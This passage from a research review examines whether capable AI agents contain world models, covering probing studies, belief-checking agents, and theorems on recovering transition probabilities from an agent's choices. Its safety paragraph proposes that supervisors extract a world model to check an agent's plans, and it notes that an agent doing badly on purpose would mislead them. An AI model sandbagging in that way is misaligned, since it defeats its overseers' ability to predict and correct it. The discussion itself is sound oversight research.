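A probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so only the models' representation of the ball is evidence that they extracted anything. Both models represented the ball's height rather poorly, although a player needs it. The pixel objective may be part of the reason, because the ball covers very few pixels. The 144-bit limit can't explain the poor result, since DIAMOND has no such limit and did no better. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, both models tracked the ball much better, with an R² of at least 0.95.

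A probe can miss information that is present. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27, while a small neural network scored 0.91 on the same vectors. A probe can also miss information stored in a part of the state it does not examine. In one of Vakalis's experiments, the network could answer questions about the task from its recurrent memory, and the task variables did not appear in the part she was probing. When she forced the answers to come from that part, the variables appeared there.

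A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information either, so Zhang also shifted IRIS's internal vectors along the direction the probe had identified for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. But a large enough shift in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions, and Zhang describes no comparison with random directions. A more convincing test would move the ball in the model's internal state and check that the ball in the predicted picture moved by the same amount.

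Even that would show only what the simulator uses, and the policy that chooses the actions may use less. Feng and colleagues came closer to testing the policy by controlling what information it received. The policy learned to lift one cube and place it on the other when it received only the objects' positions. When it also received their orientations, it learned a shortcut for cubes that were close together, rotating one directly onto the other. The extra information changed the policy's behaviour, but the policy had trained with it from the start. Finding out what a trained agent uses would require altering one feature of its state and watching its actions.

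### Correcting beliefs at the expense of the task

An agent may also keep a false picture of the world because checking it takes time. Song and Cai (2026) studied this in *Ask the World Before Acting*, using agents built on GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. Each agent's world model is an explicit list of beliefs, such as which tools are available or which doors are locked, and the environment keeps changing. The agent can check and correct one belief at a time, but each check uses a step it could have spent on the task.

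The EnvProbe system decides which of the agent's beliefs to check by adding four scores: how important the belief is to the task, how much the next action depends on it, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent says it is. On tasks that required using tools in the right order, the agent ended with 43.1% of its beliefs correct, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. Removing the agent's stated uncertainty from the sum raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8% but cut the share of tasks completed from 20.5% to 8.2%.

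Song and Cai explain the conflict with a limit on the chance of success. If an agent has H steps, spends an average of B of them on checks, and needs K effective actions to finish, then its chance of success is at most

η · (H − B) / K

where η is the highest probability that any action it takes is effective. With 20 steps, a task that needs ten effective actions and an η of 0.6, ten checks limit the chance of success to 60%, and 15 checks limit it to 30%. Their measure of accuracy also counts every belief equally, so correcting one that makes no difference to the task raises accuracy as much as correcting one that decides it.

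The conflict did not appear on the spatial tasks, where the agent had to track objects, locks and routes. There, a version that used only a belief's importance and its connection to the next action beat the baselines on both accuracy and task success. Song and Cai attribute this to shorter chains of dependent steps, which make each check interfere less with the task. A more capable model, whose actions succeed more often, might also be able to make more checks on the tool tasks without lowering its task success, but they tested only GPT-4o mini.

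## Theorems about agents that can pursue many goals

Most of the agents in those experiments learned a single game or task. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume only that an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals. They prove that, however its developers built or trained the agent, anyone who can observe its choices can work out how its environment behaves.

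### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can see the current state in full. Taking action a in state x leads to state x′ with a fixed probability P. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, so the theorem doesn't cover environments where permanent damage is possible, such as a flat in which the robot vacuum cleaner could fall downstairs and break.

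A goal consists of one or more alternative sequences of steps. Each step specifies states or actions that must come about now, next or eventually. For example, "Clean the kitchen and the living room in either order, then return to the charger" allows two sequences of three steps. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and returns one definite action. Its failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 40% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 36% of the time. This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. The definition doesn't require the agent to plan, predict or have consistent preferences.

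### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the robot stands in front of a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left first, and then the door must open on at most k of the next ten pushes, or it can turn right first, and then the door must open on more than k of them. The robot can always get back to the door, so only its first turn affects its chances.

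| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible robot switches from right to left at k = 3, so the experimenter estimates that the door opens on 3 pushes in 10. A robot with a δ of 0.5 could first switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the experimenter can only place the probability between 20% and 40%. Asking about more pushes gives a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives all the transition probabilities, which together are a world model.

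Richens and colleagues proved that the error in each probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push takes two steps of the goal and the first turn takes one, so a goal with ten pushes has a depth of 21. For δ = 0.1, the limits are as follows.

| Depth n | Largest error when P = 0.5 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

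Goal length matters more than reliability here. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) on goals of 1,001 steps has a limit of 0.071 at P = 0.5, slightly tighter than the limit for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of 101 steps.

### What the agent can still get wrong

At P = 0.01 and a depth of 101, the permitted error of 0.015 is larger than the probability. A depth of 101 allows 50 attempts, and an event with a 1% chance fails to occur in 50 attempts about 60% of the time. The best possible agent therefore bets that the event will not happen, as would an agent that believed it was impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only fairly sparse models that cover the more common transitions.

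However, the definition of the agent also covers goals other than these bets. Suppose only one action can lead to x′, and it does so 1% of the time. An agent given the goal of reaching x′ in the next step must take that action, because δ measures its success relative to the best possible. The agent must therefore know which action can cause the rare event, but it can be badly wrong about how often the event happens.

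Agents that pursue only immediate goals need to know even less. To choose the best door for reaching the study in one step, the robot only needs to know which door is more likely to lead there. It makes the same choice whether the chances are 98% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any useful limit on the probabilities, even if all the choices are optimal. Their argument uses environments in which every action has the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Such an agent may still have a model, but its success does not show that it does.

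An accurate transition model also need not include every causal relationship. Suppose a hall light and a heater always come on together. The robot can predict this perfectly, and achieve any goal in the flat, without knowing whether the light triggers the heater. That knowledge would matter only if someone disconnected the light. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in the same environment.

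### The experiment and its consequences for safety

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. A simplified version of the method then reconstructed the transition probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Steps of experience | Average error, goals with a depth setting of 10 | Depth setting of 50 | Depth setting of 600 |
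|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The reconstruction still worked because the agents did well on average, which is encouraging because no real agent succeeds at everything.

The agents in this experiment were designed to have a world model. They estimated the transition probabilities from their experience and planned with the estimates, so the experiment does not show that agents develop world models without being designed to. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives a typical error of about 0.03. The algorithm seems to have recovered roughly what the agents had learned, and longer goals could not improve on that.

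Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem could help with safety. Some safety proposals need an accurate predictive model of the agent's environment, for example to check a plan before the agent carries it out, but agents may become capable in places that their supervisors cannot model. The theorem implies that supervisors could extract a model from the agent itself, even without access to its weights. This model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, when the danger of harmful plans is greatest. The theorem also implies a limit on capability, because training an agent to generalise across many real tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

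The proposal faces practical obstacles. An environment described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion states, too many to ask about each transition separately. The method also relies on the agent trying to achieve the goals it receives, so an agent that did badly on purpose would give misleading answers. Finally, the proof recovers each probability from goals about that particular transition. A robot competent only at collecting dust would therefore reveal little about when it scratches the floor, although its owner might care more about the scratches.

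### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The original proof needs an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, but many trained agents choose partly at random. Cifuentes showed that the experimenter can still find the value of k at which such an agent's most likely first action changes. The result requires δ below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by coin toss would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The error limit is also looser. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that does not randomise.

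The other extension covers environments that the agent sees only in part, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot can achieve the goals about the sticky door by wandering at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it enough times. But to choose its first turn, it still needs to know how often the door opens.

Cifuentes explains why this is less impressive than it sounds. The goals in the proof only require the agent to judge which of two outcomes is more likely when it moves at random, not to find its way around. Random movement is good enough because the goals have no deadline, and the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The goals also refer to the real state, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the robot can observe, a blind robot could be optimal without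 knowing anything about the flat.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 attempts, the original either-or goal has 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) possible sequences of openings and failures. The simpler goals have only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. For the sticky door, one opening (30%) is less likely than three failures in a row (34%) but more likely than four (24%). Those two choices show that the door's chance of opening is between about 27.5% and 32%. For agents that do not randomise, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original limit.

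Two other papers study what an agent must remember. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that isn't told which task or environment it faces, so any knowledge of the environment must be in its memory of its own experience. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that if an agent's memory merges two histories that call for different predictions, the agent must lose some reward on bets about the future. In bottleneck terms, the history is X, the memory is Z and the future is Y. The result is close to the rule of merging two inputs only if they give the same p(y|x).

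An observer can recover an agent's full predictions from bets with varying thresholds, but generally not from fair bets. For example, a single even bet on rain shows whether the agent thinks rain is more likely than not, but not whether it puts the chance at 60% or 90%.

### Many goals under limited capacity

The theorems are compatible with the idea that agents compress their models around their goals, as the weighted Gaussian features show. Suppose each of the four features has variance 1, and the system encodes a feature only if its weight is above a threshold of 0.25. If the system's only goal puts a weight of 4 on one feature, it needs ½ log₂(4/0.25) = 2 bits for that feature and none for the other three.

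Now suppose there are four equally likely goals, each putting a weight of 4 on a different feature. The system has to form its representation before it knows which goal it will have. Each feature has an average weight of 1 and receives 1 bit, so the system needs 4 bits in all. It represents more features than it would for a single known goal, but each one less precisely.

Adding more goals of this kind does not always produce a fuller representation. The table compares the threshold of 0.25 with one of 1/64, which represents a system with much more capacity. The last column gives the number of bits needed to keep the weighted error at or below 0.25 for every goal, however unlikely.

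| Equally likely goals, each needing its own feature | Total bits, threshold 0.25 | Total bits, threshold 1/64 | Total bits, error of at most 0.25 on every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| 16 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

With the threshold at 0.25, the total stops growing after about six goals and then falls. At 16 goals, each feature is needed so rarely that none is worth encoding. With more capacity, the total keeps growing over this range. If the 16 goals shared the original four features, each feature would again have an average weight of 1, and the system would need 4 bits at the higher threshold. Pursuing more goals therefore leads to a fuller model when the goals depend on the same features, or when capacity grows with the number of goals.

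The theorem covers a case like the one in the last column, because it requires the agent to do well on every goal up to a certain depth and sets no limit on the agent's capacity. The goals can refer to any state, so if the colour of the walls is part of the state, some goals are about that colour and the agent has to succeed at those too. Because no detail is irrelevant to such an agent, the theorem does not show that a capable agent will keep details that have no bearing on its goals. It agrees with the result for value equivalence, in which a model that is right for all policies and functions must be the true one.

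### Whether greater capability leads to fuller models

Capable agents tend to face more varied demands, which favours fuller models of the world. In Vakalis's experiments, each independent target added a dimension to what a trained model represented. But the number of goals matters less than the number of features on which success depends. A robot rewarded only for removing dust in a flat with pets, stairs and small children has to predict all of them to do its job well.

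Uncertainty about future goals has a similar effect if the objective rewards the agent for being prepared. A robot whose owner often assigns new jobs loses reward if it has forgotten the layout of a room it hasn't needed lately. A program trained on one game with MuZero's method has no such incentive.

Greater capacity makes weakly relevant features worth keeping, but more capable agents also take in more detail. If an agent's capacity grows tenfold while the detail available to it grows a thousandfold, its model can record much more and still leave out a larger share of that detail. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a world model needs only the information that is useful for prediction and decisions, not every aspect of the environment.

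A complete model may also be smaller than the full transition table. If the 30 yes-or-no facts each changed independently, in a way that depended only on the fact's current value and the agent's action, 300 probabilities would describe the whole environment under five actions. The full table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. An agent that found such regularities could store a complete model in little memory. Nobody knows where real environments lie between these extremes.

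Agents can also look things up. Richens and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour does not need explicit representations. The robot in their proof must choose its first turn before it can push the door, so it cannot test the door first. Many real tasks allow an agent to try first, and an agent that can easily check a fact has little reason to store it. We would therefore expect agents to have detailed models of what is slow, dangerous or impossible to check, and rough models of the rest. Checking is not always easy, however. For Song and Cai's agents, each check used up a step.

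The theorem concerns only the agent's chance of success, so an accident that seldom happens barely affects δ. In rate-distortion theory, it can still be optimal to use many bits for a rare event if the loss function penalises errors about it heavily enough. Whether a capable agent models a rare accident accurately may therefore depend on whether its objective penalises the accident.

These arguments suggest that more capable agents will have broader models but will still leave out details that are rare, easy to check or irrelevant to the objective. They do not establish how much an agent will leave out, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured for a general agent, such as how strongly its training penalises each bit of information it keeps.

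### Whether the policy contains a model

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the conference version of their proof as *General agents need world models*, and the later version changed "need" to "contain". The later wording fits the proof better, because "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model. Richens and colleagues say the proof establishes that a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

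Earlier results of this type were weaker still. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". According to Richens and colleagues, the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. A policy that takes the same action in every state would count as a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth suggests that the original may have "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper he had seen.

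*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes a version of the theorem, proved by Wentworth, in which the regulator maximises expected utility and uses no unnecessary randomness. Its action then depends only on the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. The regulator can still compress its observations heavily, because observations that support different probabilities can call for the same action.

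The extraction result is stronger because the choices determine the actual probabilities. Even so, a robot could in principle contain only a table with one entry per goal. For the sticky door, the entries would be "right" up to k = 2 and "left" from k = 3. An observer could work out from the table that the door opens on about 30% of pushes, but nothing in the robot makes that prediction. Measured by mutual information, the table contains the model. But mutual information does not depend on how awkwardly a system stores its information, so it cannot show whether the robot could use the probability for anything else.

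Limited capacity makes such a table implausible for a general agent. With 20 states and five actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of state-action pairs, any of which could be a single step of a goal, and Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The full list of transition probabilities has only 2,000 entries. A system of limited size that achieves most of these goals must compute its choices from something more compact, and a transition model is the obvious candidate. In this respect, the need to compress favours a world model, because the model is a short description of a very large number of correct choices. This argument is weaker for an agent that handles only a few kinds of goal.

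An experimenter could test whether the robot has a model or a table by changing one fact. Suppose the door now opens on 60% of pushes, and the robot learns this only while pursuing goals about cleaning the room behind it. If the robot has a model, its choices should also change for other goals that involve the door, such as reaching the charger, which it can also do by a longer route. If it has a table, it would have to relearn each choice separately.

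The same algorithm could also help measure distortion. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model rather than the real environment, the algorithm recovers that model with the same error bounds. An experimenter could then compare the recovered probabilities with the true ones and check whether the largest errors are in transitions that matter little to the agent's objective. This approach would have to assume that the agent has a model, and it would still recover little about rare events from agents with limited horizons.
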